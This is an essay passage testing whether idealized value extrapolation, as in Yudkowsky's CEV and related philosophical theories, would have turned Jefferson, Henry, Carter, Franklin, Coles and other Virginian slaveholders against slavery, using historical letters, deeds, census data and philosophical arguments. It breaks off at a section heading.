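Robert Carter III, one of the richest men in Virginia, owned more than three times as many people as Washington did. Colonial Williamsburg's *Robert Carter III* (2025) traces his change of mind to 1777, when he developed a severe fever after a smallpox inoculation and became convinced he had died and seen God. He became a Baptist and joined a congregation where black and white members, enslaved and free, worshipped together. By 1780 he was telling his overseers to stop physical punishments, though he did not dismiss those who ignored him. He later sent his youngest sons to school in Rhode Island and refused to let them come home when their mother died, because he thought a slave society would harm them.

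In 1788 he wrote to a minister in London that "tolerating slavery indicates great depravity of mind", according to Slavery and Remembrance. Three years later he filed a deed to free 452 people. Prince William County (2024) reproduces its opening, where he declared slavery "contrary to the true principles of Religion & justice". He said it was his duty to free his slaves if he could do so without breaking the law or harming others.

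Jefferson also wanted emancipation only if it was practicable, but the condition became his reason to wait, while Carter tried to work out how to meet it. Carter freed people in groups according to age, beginning with fifteen people in February 1792, and leased them land, sometimes turning away white tenants. An anonymous letter compared him to a man who burns down his own house without caring whether the fire spreads to his neighbors. In 1793 he left for Baltimore for good. Some of his heirs challenged the deed in court, but Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld it in 1808, four years after his death, as Colonial Williamsburg's *A Future and a Hope* recounts.

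The final number of people freed is uncertain. The Foundation for Historic Christ Church's *Robert Carter III's 1791 Deed of Gift* puts it above 500, while the Nomini Hall Slave Legacy Project's *Nomini Hall Historical Timeline* documents 283 releases by name, spread over thirty-five years.

Religion seems to have changed Carter most, but Colonial Williamsburg thinks he also wanted a quiet life without a planter's duties. He had lost interest in public affairs before his fever, and he had less to give up than a man who loved his plantation.

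Carter's vision complicates his use as evidence about extrapolation. If he did not really die and see God in 1777, the "knew more" condition would remove the belief that started his change. He might have reached the same conclusion without it, since he appealed to justice as well as religion, but his case doesn't show that information and clear thinking would have been enough. His church didn't reliably lead people to oppose slavery either. As Baptists tried to attract wealthier white members, his congregation began to accept slavery and segregate its services, and Carter helped found another.

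### Franklin

Better information does seem to have made a difference in Benjamin Franklin's case. He owned slaves from about 1735, and his Philadelphia newspaper ran advertisements for slave sales. In a 1751 essay on population, he argued that slave labor was more expensive than free labor in Britain and wrote that almost every slave was a thief "by nature".

In 1763 Franklin visited a school for black children in Philadelphia. He reported that they learned as quickly as white children, and that he had a higher opinion of black people's natural abilities than ever before. When he reprinted the essay in 1769, he changed the sentence to blame the thefts on slavery. Jefferson received similar evidence from Banneker and eventually found reasons to discount it. Franklin had a few household slaves and a fortune from printing, so he had much less to gain than Jefferson from believing that black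 people were naturally inferior.

Benjamin Franklin went beyond correcting a factual mistake and came to oppose slavery publicly. By 1772, influenced by the Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet, he had attacked the slave trade in a London newspaper. He became president of Pennsylvania's abolition society in 1787, at eighty-one, and in February 1790 he signed its petition asking Congress to act against slavery. A few weeks before he died, he published a satire in which an Algerian official defends enslaving Christians with the arguments that a Georgia congressman had just used to defend slavery in America.

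Evidence, Quaker friends and years of living in London and Paris had time to influence Franklin. His case is good evidence for the first two verdicts, that slavery is wrong and that the law should end it. We can learn little from it about the third, whether a man will free his own slaves, because little of Franklin's income depended on slaves.

### Coles and Jefferson

Coles changed his mind through argument while he was a student at the College of William and Mary. He heard its president, Bishop James Madison, lecture on the rights of man, and asked how, given those rights, anyone could hold a slave. The bishop admitted that he could not justify it. Coles resolved to free any slaves he inherited, but kept this from his father, who might have left them to someone else if he had known.

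In 1814 Edward Coles was twenty-seven and private secretary to President Madison. In *Letter from Edward Coles to Thomas Jefferson (July 31, 1814)*, he asked Jefferson to draw up a plan of gradual emancipation and publicly support it. If Jefferson expected to fail, Coles suggested, he could leave the plan behind at his death, after which his opinions would carry even more weight. Coles added that he had decided not to hold slaves, although it meant leaving Virginia, his relations and his friends.

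Jefferson agreed with almost everything in the letter. He wrote that the love of justice and the love of country "plead equally the cause of these people", and that time had only strengthened his own views. Yet he urged Coles not to free his slaves and leave. He doubted whether freed people could look after themselves, and he argued that Virginia would lose part of its "stock of sound disposition" if men like Coles went away. He wanted Coles to stay, speak and write against slavery "softly but steadily", gather allies, and then press for a law.

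Jefferson had a point that if everyone who opposed slavery left Virginia, those who remained would never vote to end it. But this is an argument for staying in Virginia, not for keeping slaves there. He also overstated the difficulty when he told Coles that the law did not let owners turn their slaves loose. In 1814 a Virginian could still free his slaves, as long as they left the state within a year.

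In *Letter from Edward Coles to Thomas Jefferson (September 26, 1814)*, Coles answered that he would gladly stay if he thought he could do any good, but he did not believe a young man could. He argued that public opinion had to be led by someone with an established reputation, because "a mere passive principle of right" was up against "habit and interest". When it came to Jefferson's age, he replied that Franklin had been just as active at an older age. He also gave Franklin too much credit for ridding Pennsylvania of slavery, since the legislature passed its abolition act in 1780 while Franklin was in France.

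In the spring of 1819 Coles set out for Illinois with most of the enslaved people he had inherited, fewer than twenty in all. On the Ohio River he told them they were free, and he later gave each family 160 acres. He became governor of Illinois in 1822 and helped defeat an attempt to legalize slavery there.

Coles and Jefferson shared their moral premises and much of their information, but reached opposite conclusions on the third verdict. They disagreed about what one man's example could achieve, and they had very different amounts to lose. Coles was young and unmarried and held few people in slavery. Jefferson was seventy-one, held more than two hundred, and was deeply in debt. Under Virginia law, an indebted master's creditors could still claim people he had freed. Jefferson did not, however, tell Coles about his debts.

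### The law of 1782

Virginia's 1782 manumission law was something like a test of the third verdict on a whole population of slaveholders. Under a 1723 law, a master had needed permission from the governor and Council to free anyone, and had to show that the slave had performed some special service. From 1782 he could free a slave by will, or by a written document that he acknowledged in the county court or proved there with two witnesses. He had to support any freed people who were over forty-five or whom the court thought unsound in mind or body, as well as males under twenty-one and females under eighteen. A freed person who left the county without a copy of the document could go to jail. USGenWeb's *Laws of Virginia, May 1782* has the full text of the 1782 law.

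Slaveholders who privately wanted to free people could now do so. Census figures in UMBC's *Slave, Free Black, and White Population, 1780-1830* show how much Virginia changed. The free column covers all free people who were not white, nearly all of them black.

| Year | Free | Enslaved | Free share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 12,866 | 292,627 | 4.2% |
| 1800 | 20,493 | 346,671 | 5.6% |
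| 1810 | 30,570 | 392,518 | 7.2% |

Virginia's free Black population was about 3,000 in 1780, according to Voorn's *The Revolutionary Virginia Manumission Law of 1782* (2020), so it grew roughly tenfold by 1810. But some of that growth came from births to people who were already free. Macmillan's *The Revolution and Slavery, 1776–1800* estimates that masters freed 10,000 people after the 1782 act, and other estimates are about twice as high. Even 20,000 would be less than 7 percent of the number enslaved in 1790. Between 1790 and 1810, the enslaved population grew by almost 100,000, more than five times the growth of the free Black population.

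Many owners who freed people gave moral reasons. Voorn read 392 deeds from around Petersburg and found that they often mentioned natural rights. In 1783 Joseph Hill of Isle of Wight County wrote that "freedom is a natural right" and cited Virginia's bill of rights. In 1787 George Corbin of Accomack County gave "Motives of Humanity, Justice, and Policy" as his reasons, according to *Virginia Slaves Freed in Virginia after 1782*. Quakers and others often copied standard wording, so a deed's phrasing is weak evidence of what a particular signer thought, and his giving up valuable property is better evidence.

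Others freed people without objecting to slavery. In his 1787 will, Joseph Williams of Prince George County promised a man named Toby freedom and thirty acres after Williams's wife died. He also ordered the sale of another man, Jack, to pay his own debts, and left his wife a girl named Anaky and a child named Fanny.

Motives also changed over time. Howard Temperley's review of *Race and Liberty in the New Nation*, a 2006 book by the historian Eva Sheppard Wolf, summarizes her findings from these deeds. Early deeds commonly included statements against slavery. Later ones suggest that masters were promising freedom to make people work harder, which strengthened their control. Some masters sold slaves their freedom, and Wolf found people who spent forty years buying themselves and their families. The number of releases also varied by place, and was unusually large in Accomack County after tobacco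 farming collapsed there.

In 1806 Virginia's legislature required newly freed people to leave the state within a year. Temperley attributes this to fading Revolutionary ideals and to white alarm at the number of free black people, heightened by the revolution in Haiti and a planned slave revolt near Richmond in 1800. Voorn adds that the spread of cotton had raised the value of Virginia's slaves. From then on, freeing someone could force that person to choose between freedom and staying with a husband, wife or child who was still enslaved.

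### How much do these cases count?

Washington, Carter, Franklin and Coles are famous partly because they came to reject slavery, so their histories can't show how often slaveholders did. The Virginia figures are a better guide. Gellman (2007) writes in *Gellman reviews Wolf, Race and Liberty* that the Revolution made some slaveholders doubt slavery but didn't weaken white Virginians' commitment to it. Voorn names Washington as the only leading Virginia founder who used the 1782 law to free his slaves by will, though George Wythe, who signed the Declaration, also freed several people.

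The low numbers probably understate how much reflection could change slaveholders' views. A master who freed his slaves lost much of his wealth, angered his neighbors and might face a lawsuit from his own children, so some may have concluded that slavery was wrong and kept their slaves anyway. But the men who changed also had help from other people, which extra facts and time to think would not provide. In an interview for Harvard GSAS's *Between Slavery and Liberty*, Wolf says that people change their views "usually not by themselves, but in community". Carter had his congregation, Franklin his Quaker friends and Washington his officers. This fits Yudkowsky's condition about growing up together better than it fits his other conditions, although Virginia's other communities mostly discouraged people from rejecting slavery.

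The record best supports the first verdict. Carter, Franklin and Coles judged slavery wrong. Jefferson and Henry did too, but they kept their slaves. All five began with religious or political principles that condemned slavery, so their examples tell us little about someone like Pinckney, who claimed no such principle.

The second verdict, wanting abolition, was also fairly common, but it did not always follow from the first. *Race and Liberty in the New Nation* (LSU Press) reports Wolf's finding that antislavery feeling in Virginia peaked in the 1830s, not during the Revolution. By then, according to Temperley, both sides of the debate assumed that freedom was for white people. Opponents of slavery pictured a state of free white farmers and hoped to send the freed people to Africa.

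The third verdict was rare, and most of those who reached it found a way to give up less. Washington freed his slaves only in his will, Coles had few people to free, and many later masters made their slaves pay for their freedom. Carter freed hundreds during his lifetime, although his children expected to inherit them. His example shows that a great planter could free his slaves, but he had already stopped wanting the life that slavery paid for, and Jefferson never stopped wanting it.

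## What if the person he wished to be was a good master?

Robert Carter freed hundreds of people after he stopped wanting a planter's life. Jefferson kept wanting it, and new facts and longer thought might not have weakened that desire. Yudkowsky's condition "were more the people we wished we were" addresses desires directly, by letting a man's wishes about his own character decide which of his other desires he keeps.

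If extrapolation makes a founder more like the man he wished to be, its effect depends on what sort of man that was. Some slaveholders wished they could bring themselves to live without slaves, while others wished to be better masters.

### The ashamed master

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, based only on evidence from Fred's own mind. He uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what, being human, we wish we were.

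He places Fred's case at medium distance, meaning Fred would not readily agree, but suspects that the distance would seem short if people could routinely alter their own characters. Fred's regret at having planned the murder would then seem as predictable as his disappointment at finding the box empty.

Patrick Henry was closer to agreement than Fred is. Fred gives a false reason for his plan, so somebody would first have to show him the hatred behind it. Henry had named his motive, convenience, and refused to defend it. Nothing else in his letter explains why he would have kept his slaves if he had cared about convenience only as much as he thought he should.

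Henry's later life fits the comparison less well. Yudkowsky expects Fred's wish to deepen over the years, but Henry lived another twenty-six years after writing his letter and remained a slaveholder. His 1798 will merely allowed his widow to free one or two of his slaves if she chose. Perhaps Henry's wish was never much more than a sentiment. But all that time his comfort and income gave him reasons not to act on it, and the extrapolation would weaken their influence on him. He is still the founder whom this condition would most clearly turn into an emancipator.

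Jefferson's shame was less personal. In his 1814 letter to Coles, he called it "a moral reproach to us" that justice had pleaded so long in vain for the enslaved. By "us" he meant Virginians in general, and he did not fault his own wants as Henry did. Acting on this kind of shame would make Jefferson wish for a better Virginia, but it might not weaken his attachment to Monticello.

### The honorable patriarch

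Jefferson also had a picture of himself that involved no shame. In November 1793, shortly before he resigned as secretary of state, he wrote to his friend Angelica Schuyler Church about going home. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Angelica Schuyler Church*, he looked forward to building his house, farming his fields and being able "to watch for the happiness of those who labor for mine". A longer text, *To Mrs. Church Germantown, November 27th, 1793*, adds that one of his daughters had married well and that, if the other did the same, he would think himself "as blessed as the most blessed of the patriarchs".

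American Heritage, a history magazine, treats this phrase as showing how Jefferson saw himself, but a pleasantry about sons-in-law is weak evidence for that. The line about laborers is better evidence, because it describes a life he was eager to return to. He wrote as if he and the laborers looked after one another's happiness, although only he was free to leave.

The comparison with patriarchs was old in Virginia. In 1726 the planter William Byrd II told an English correspondent that he lived like one of them, among his flocks, herds, bondmen and bondwomen, dependent on nobody but Providence. The patriarchs of Genesis owned slaves, so a planter who knew his Bible could regard living like them as a respectable ambition.

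A planter who wholeheartedly holds this ideal wants to be just, generous and even-tempered with the people who depend on him, and he wants them to obey him out of respect. He often falls short and regrets it. If he became more like the man he wishes to be, he would feed and clothe people better, dismiss a brutal overseer, and refuse to sell children away from their parents. He would also stay out of debt, since creditors might otherwise force him to sell the people he had promised to protect. But he would not free the people he enslaved, because his ideal requires him to have people who depend on him.

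Slaveholders expressed parts of this ideal in their writing. Richard Furman said that the Golden Rule required masters to be kind. Jefferson told Coles to keep his slaves and to feed and clothe them well. When Washington refused to bargain with Ona Judge because he would not "reward unfaithfulness", he assumed that she owed him loyalty.

Under this condition, Henry would become an emancipator and the patriarch a kinder owner. Whoever runs the extrapolation cannot reject the patriarch's ideal as bad, because the standard has to come from the man himself. Yudkowsky's word "humane" does not exclude him either, since he wishes to be more humane and would become so.

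### Why should a wish about desires win?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions why a person's wishes about their desires should override the desires themselves, as the condition assumes. He describes a woman called Harriet who sadistically wants a co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't want this. Theories of idealized values usually keep the wish and remove the sadism, but Carlsmith writes that "Both, after all, are just desires."

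One answer is that the extrapolation imposes nothing on Harriet, because she disowns the sadism, as Henry disowned his love of convenience. But Henry acted on that love of convenience every day for decades, and anyone who gives this answer has to explain why his letter represents him better than the way he lived.

Another answer is that a person has to settle such conflicts somehow to have coherent values. That is true, but Henry could have settled his by giving up the scruple. Carlsmith thinks more can be said for coherence than he says in the essay. He concludes that people may choose to treat an idealized self as an authority, but nothing outside them makes it one.

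The rule can also favor slavery, as Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* illustrates. Huck helps a man named Jim escape from slavery, though he believes this is theft and that he will go to hell for it. He wishes he were a better boy, so he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, but then he remembers Jim's kindness and tears it up. If Huck were more the boy he wished he were, he would have sent the letter. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used Huck's case in 1974 to argue that a person's sympathies can be better than his principles.

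Like Huck, a planter might feel pity when he saw a whipping or a sale, and regard it as a weakness in someone responsible for keeping order. Jefferson came close to this attitude when he dismissed scruples about taking infants from their mothers as "straining at a gnat". If the extrapolation always favors second-order desires, it would remove this planter's pity, which may be the best thing about him.

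A defender of the rule could reply that Huck's wish rests on false beliefs. He thinks that God punishes people for helping slaves escape, and he would probably stop wishing to be "good" in this sense if he knew otherwise. The other conditions might correct a planter's ideal in the same way, but only if that ideal also depends on a mistake.

### Changing places with a slave

Suppose the patriarch makes no mistakes of fact or reasoning. He knows that the people he enslaves want to leave and could support themselves, and that freeing them would not start a war of extermination. He has never believed that all men are equal, and he wants a household ranked from master down to slave for its own sake.

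R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought that moral language itself could put pressure on such a man. The Japanese captured Hare at Singapore in 1942 and put him to forced labor on the railway from Siam into Burma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*.

Hare's argument starts from a case about debt. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put their debtors in prison. If B says only "I will put A into prison", we may have no argument against him. If he says "I ought to", he commits himself to a principle that applies to everyone, perhaps that creditors should imprison debtors who won't otherwise pay. C should then imprison B too, which B is unlikely to accept. Hare thought the argument worked even if B owed nothing, because B would still have to accept being imprisoned if he were in A's situation.

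A planter who says he ought to keep a man enslaved must be willing to be enslaved himself in that man's situation. He can't exempt himself by citing skin color, because he must imagine having the other man's color too. Furman thought he could pass a similar test, since in a slave's place he would reasonably ask only for kindness. But on Hare's later account, a person who imagines himself in someone else's position must give weight to what that person wants, and the slave might want his freedom more than a kinder master.

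A slaveholder can escape Hare's argument in two ways. The first is to decline to make a moral judgment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out anyone can do. Henry came close to this when he kept his slaves and said that he could not justify it. The second is to accept the conclusion. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare admitted that his argument could not defeat a fanatic, his term for someone who cares so much about an ideal that he will sacrifice his own interests to it. The book's chapter "Toleration and Fanaticism" discusses the fascist as the main example. A fanatical Nazi would agree that he should die if he turned out to be Jewish. A fanatical patriarch would say that if he had been born a slave, his master should have kept him, however much he hated it.

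Hare later tried to close this gap by treating an ideal as one more preference and weighing it against everyone else's. Jefferson held more than two hundred people in slavery when Coles wrote to him. For his ideal to prevail under this method, a patriarch with that many slaves would have to want his ranked household more strongly than all of them together wanted to be free, and it is hard to believe that any patriarch ever did.

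But this method requires much more of the patriarch than consistency. According to the encyclopedia, critics found it implausible that merely making universal moral judgments could commit someone to maximizing the satisfaction of preferences. The patriarch could reply that his "ought" refers to an order in which some people rightly govern others, and that he has never agreed to count preferences.

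In a 1979 essay on slavery, Hare also considered good masters, imagining an island whose slaves lived under such mild laws that poor free people from a neighboring island tried to join them. He argued that real masters would be unlikely to stay humane, and that slavery in practice therefore increases misery. He did not object that the imagined system violated fundamental rights. His argument is a good one about human planters, but it is weaker against the extrapolated patriarch, because the extrapolation has given him the steady kindness that Hare thought masters would lack. The extrapolation does not give him willing slaves, however, and poor free Virginians did not ask to join Jefferson's slaves at Monticello as the free people in Hare's example did.

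### Would he have any reason to free them?

Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, doubted that argument could persuade everyone. In *Internal and external reasons*, he claims that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from his existing motives, could lead him to it. People can still be wrong about their own reasons. A man who wants gin may think he has a reason to drink what is in a bottle, but he has none if the bottle contains petrol.

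Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insists he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no reasoning from his own motives would lead him to enlist. Williams thinks the family is bluffing if it knows this and still says he has a reason to enlist.

The same would apply to the patriarch if deliberation could not lead him from his motives to emancipation. We could call him cruel or selfish, which Williams allows may be sensible, but we would be wrong to call him irrational. People often resist this conclusion by supposing that such a man must know better deep down. Williams describes a similar reaction to a patient who refuses the medicine he needs and says he has no interest in his health. We still tell him he has a reason to take it, because we suspect that at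 some level he wants to be well. That suspicion may be right, but it is a guess about what the patient wants.

Williams's view gives abolitionists more room to argue than it first appears to. He counts loyalties, emotional reactions and habits of judgment among a person's motives, along with desires. He also says that deliberation includes imagination, and that someone may lose a desire once he vividly pictures what it involves. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". Even Carter's religious change might then count as a kind of deliberation, although his vision started with a fever. If so, the extrapolator has to decide how much conversion to allow, and the patriarch's verdict on slavery could depend on that decision.

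In *Morality as consistency in living*, Allan Gibbard (1999) imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the cruel Roman emperor who aims to make other people suffer. He overlooks no fact and never contradicts himself. If reasons depend only on what a person would value after reflection, this Caligula seems to have good reason to torture people.

Sharon Street accepts that result. She is a Humean constructivist, which means she thinks a person's reasons are whatever follows from the values he happens to start with, once he has made them coherent. She defended this view in a paper about a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics and argues that we misjudge them because we have not imagined them in enough detail. According to Richard Chappell's reply, *Against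 a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street points out that if the man starts minding the pain as soon as Tuesday arrives, his earlier and later selves will be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer.

According to a commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of her answer about Caligula seems to be that strictly moral reasons are separate from the reasons a person has overall, so our sense of how the word "moral" works can't settle what Caligula has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* suggests a similar answer for Williams. A bank robber who cares about nothing that honesty achieves may have no reason to stop, but he still faces a moral demand to stop, based on other people's reasons and their sympathy for his victims.

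This distinction affects the first of the three verdicts on slavery, because a coherent patriarch could agree that slavery is morally wrong, in the sense that it breaks the rules people call moral, and not care. He would have given that verdict in name only. But neither Street nor Williams would require anyone else to respect his wishes. The people he enslaved would still have every reason to escape, and their friends would have reason to help them.

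The patriarch is a more troubling example than Caligula because he is much easier to imagine. Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, but many people want land, family, respect and an orderly household. The patriarch only has to want these in a certain form and give other people's freedom little weight. But his more ordinary values also make him easier to persuade. An abolitionist could appeal to his concern for justice and for the happiness of his dependents, whereas Caligula has no affection to appeal to.

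### Does valuing himself commit him to valuing them?

Kantian philosophers think that even Caligula has made a mistake. In *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 Tanner Lectures, Christine Korsgaard tries to show that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing humanity in everyone.

Korsgaard's argument begins with the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a conception of themselves that they value, such as being a parent, a citizen or, for the patriarch, a master. She calls these conceptions practical identities. A person can give up any particular one, but without any he would have no reason to do anything. He needs one because he is a reflective creature who requires reasons, which is what Korsgaard means by his humanity. So if he takes any of his reasons seriously, he has to value his own humanity.

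Korsgaard then extends the argument to other people by denying that reasons are private. If someone you are hurting asks how you would like it if he did the same to you, you hear his words as giving you a reason to stop, and you would have to try to hear them as mere noise. She concludes that you can't treat your own humanity as a source of reasons while denying that his is one too.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to Korsgaard with a case very similar to the patriarch's. He described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor, and who seems to have everything Korsgaard says creates an obligation. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligations are real in a sense, but that the Mafioso would give up his role if he kept reflecting until he reached a satisfactory answer. Her reply assumes nobody could be satisfied with the Mafioso's answer, which Cohen doubted.

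The argument is weakest where it moves from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's. A planter may have to value his own power to choose, but he can value it just because it is his. A discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where people often debate Yudkowsky's ideas, tried to bridge this gap with an example of two slave owners, Jill and Jane. Both know that their slaves want freedom more than they themselves want comfort. Jill frees hers, while Jane follows her own weaker preference because it is the only one she can feel. A critic objected that people care about others because natural selection gave them that concern, and that an agent without it could be just as clever. Jill's defender replied that Jane, unlike Jill, mistakes a limit on her perception for a fact about what matters. A young woman can't feel the wants of the pensioner she will become either, but she can still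 consider them when she decides whether to spend her savings. The comparison is suggestive, but the young woman would be saving for her own future self, while Jane would be giving up comfort for other people.

Slavery gives the Kantian a better argument, because masters already treated slaves as people who could act for reasons. They gave orders, expected slaves to understand them, and punished disobedience as a fault. Southern law held slaves responsible for crimes. *Federalist* No. 54, published in February 1788 and usually attributed to Madison, presents a southerner's case for counting slaves when apportioning seats in Congress. The southerner says that the law, by punishing a slave for violence, treats him "as a moral person, not as a mere article of property". Frederick Douglass used similar laws in his 1852 speech to show that slaveholders had already conceded that the slave was a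 responsible being.

This argument is stronger against the patriarch than against a man who only wanted cheap labor. The patriarch wants the people he enslaves to respect and obey him because they judge him worthy of it, so he already values their judgment. If they judge that they would rather be free, he can ignore them only by treating that same judgment as worthless.

Still, he could answer that soldiers and children also act for reasons, and that someone else may properly command them. The comparison is poor, because a soldier can usually finish his service and a child grows up. But the pure patriarch does not think that lifelong command needs a special justification, so he does not have to find a better comparison. The Kantian argument would expose a great deal of bad faith in real planters, but it probably would not refute the invented one.

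### Was any planter so consistent?

The best answer to the patriarch may be that nobody like him existed. LessWrong users debated this in the comments on *Why Eat Less Meat?*, an essay arguing that people who care about suffering should care about animals. In a discussion of whether CEV would give weight to animals, one commenter proposed nineteenth-century southern slave owners as a simpler case. He expected their CEV to value Black and white people almost equally.

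Another commenter asked what would happen if white superiority were a terminal value for the slave owners. The first commenter replied that education can change terminal values. If extrapolated slave owners were still racist, he argued, then either the facts justified racism or the owners had standards of rationality radically unlike ours. They might, for example, not care whether their moral intuitions were consistent, or give no weight to intuitions that involve empathy. He also asked how society could have got rid of their attitudes so quickly if new experience could not change them.

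A third commenter was less confident. He thought that a value that changes with education was probably never terminal, and that human values may be too messy for the term to apply. People move between egalitarian and hierarchical ethics without brain injury or drugs, so human nature does not require either one. He therefore thought CEV was only as good as the values it starts from. It could resolve contradictions and correct biases, but it might not find universal values if it extrapolated only one group. He did not expect the slave owners' CEV to permit slavery, because the historical arguments for slavery seemed poor to him, but he would not have been very surprised if it did.

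The third commenter had the stronger argument. Calhoun and Fitzhugh valued consistency and achieved it by giving up equality, so someone could remain racist after extrapolation without having strange standards of rationality. American attitudes also did not change especially quickly. A war ended slavery in 1865, and Congress did not outlaw most segregation until 1964. By then, probably no former slave owner was alive, so much of the change consisted of new generations thinking differently from their grandparents.

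People change without brain injury, which is good evidence against a fixed, pure patriarch but does not show which way he would change. Some slaveholders' children became abolitionists, and some of the founders' successors became more willing to defend slavery than the founders had been. This evidence supports spread, Yudkowsky's term for an extrapolation that could have more than one result.

Better evidence against the patriarch comes from what real planters believed about the people they owned. In June 1865 Augustin Taveau, a South Carolina planter, wrote to the *New York Tribune* that he had once thought slaves "content, happy, and attached to their masters", but now called this a delusion. He asked why, if they were so attached, they had deserted their masters for an enemy they did not know. He said that "events and reflection" had changed his mind. By then the South had lost the war,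 so he had little to lose by changing his mind, and he was writing for a northern newspaper. But a sincere patriarch would have to ask the same question, because his ideal depended on his slaves' loyalty and not just their labor.

Jefferson could have asked the same question in 1781, when about thirty of his slaves left with the British. If his ideal was to watch over people who were glad to be in his care, then had he known the truth about them, he would have realized that he had never achieved it. He would also have realized that he could find out who wanted to stay only by letting them leave. A master who knew this and kept them anyway would give up the part of the ideal that made it honorable. He could still want obedience, and no fact or argument would necessarily remove that desire, but he could no longer describe it to Angelica Church as watching for their happiness.

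## What would an ideal advisor tell him to do?

Jefferson was deeply in debt when Edward Coles wrote to him in 1814. He could free the people he held, keep them or sell them. An ideal advisor theorist would ask which of these a fully informed Jefferson would want the real one to do.

Other philosophers have imagined improved people to define right and wrong, rather than what is good for a person. The two projects are easy to confuse because both begin by supplying facts the person lacks. But Jefferson could get opposite answers from them without any contradiction, since keeping slaves might be good for him and still be wrong.

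### Advice from a fully informed Jefferson

Peter Railton set out his version in his 1986 article *Moral Realism*. He takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and unlimited imagination, who makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Something is good for A if A+ would want himself to desire it if he were in A's place.

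Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

A fully informed Jefferson would know much that the Jefferson of 1814 did not. In 1818 he guaranteed $20,000 of loans for a friend, Wilson Cary Nicholas, who went bankrupt the next year. Jefferson died owing more than $100,000. In January 1827 his grandson put 130 people from Monticello up for auction, and the family later sold the house. Some of the advice is therefore as simple as Lonnie's. Jefferson should refuse to guarantee Nicholas's loans, spend less, and sell land while it still fetches a good price.

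The advice about the people he held depends on what the informed Jefferson cares about. Suppose he still cares most about Monticello, his books and his family. Slave labor supported all three, and creditors could claim anyone he freed, so he would probably want the real Jefferson to keep his slaves. He might also advise selling some before prices fell in the panic of 1819. That could be sound advice for keeping Monticello, but it has no bearing on whether slavery is right.

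Railton accepts results like this. He is defining "non-moral" good, and he admits that some people "might have objective interests in things we find wrong or repulsive". He considers it wishful thinking to deny that such an interest could ever be part of someone's good, and would rather call the interest immoral.

Vivid knowledge might also change what the informed Jefferson cares about. Jefferson's will freed Joseph Fossett, a blacksmith, but buyers at the auction took Fossett's wife and several of their children. Someone who fully grasped what that day was like for the Fossetts might want to prevent it even if it meant losing Monticello. But he would want this for their sake, and it is unclear whether such a desire counts toward Jefferson's own good. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that these theories usually leave some of a person's informed desires out of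 his good, so that he can knowingly sacrifice himself for others, but that philosophers have found it difficult to say which ones to leave out. Whether emancipation is good for Jefferson or a sacrifice depends on whether we count this desire.

It is also unclear how the informed Jefferson should decide what to advise. He no longer has the same goals as the real Jefferson, as Shemmer (2011) points out in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*. If an informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for his uninformed counterpart, we should conclude that he wants the counterpart to suffer, not that hard work is good for the counterpart. An informed Jefferson horrified at his past might want the real one to lose Monticello as punishment. We could require the advisor to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which the theory was supposed to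 define.

Shemmer proposes instead that the real person must in principle be able to accept the advice as reasonable, perhaps with the help of someone he has good reason to trust. In Shemmer's example, an informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts allow but do not require, and the real person would be unreasonable to follow him. So if an informed Jefferson urged emancipation because of a vision like Robert Carter's, his advice might fail this test. Advice based on natural rights would pass, because Jefferson already believed in them.

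### Brandt's test for desires

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, proposed a test of desires that doesn't involve an advisor. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the times when they matter, without anyone praising, scolding or rewarding him. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it.

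Brandt used only information available in the person's own time, including the science of the day and evidence that anyone could have consulted. His Jefferson could therefore learn how free black Virginians were earning a living, but not about the Civil War.

Cognitive psychotherapy can change desires that facts do not refute, such as Jefferson's dislike of racial mixture. Repeated exposure to the facts might weaken the dislike, as it can weaken a fear of dogs. Brandt expected exposure to weaken attitudes that people picked up from their parents and neighbors or based on a few unusual cases.

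Jefferson's life was a rough test of this, since he lived for decades alongside Sally Hemings and her children without losing the dislike. Brandt could reply, probably correctly, that Jefferson lived near the relevant facts without ever making himself think about them.

His love of Monticello would be harder to weaken. He designed the house himself and spent about forty years building and rebuilding it, so he knew what living there was like. Vivid thinking could even make him less willing to give up his slaves. Allan Gibbard imagined a civil servant who stays honest only because he never dwells on what a bribe would buy. If Jefferson kept picturing his daughter and her children being turned out of Monticello, he might likewise lose his wish to do justice to the enslaved and keep his attachment to the house. By Brandt's test, his desire to keep his slaves would then be rational. An abolitionist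 could accept this conclusion about Jefferson's desires without changing any of his beliefs about slavery.

### Counting everyone's interests

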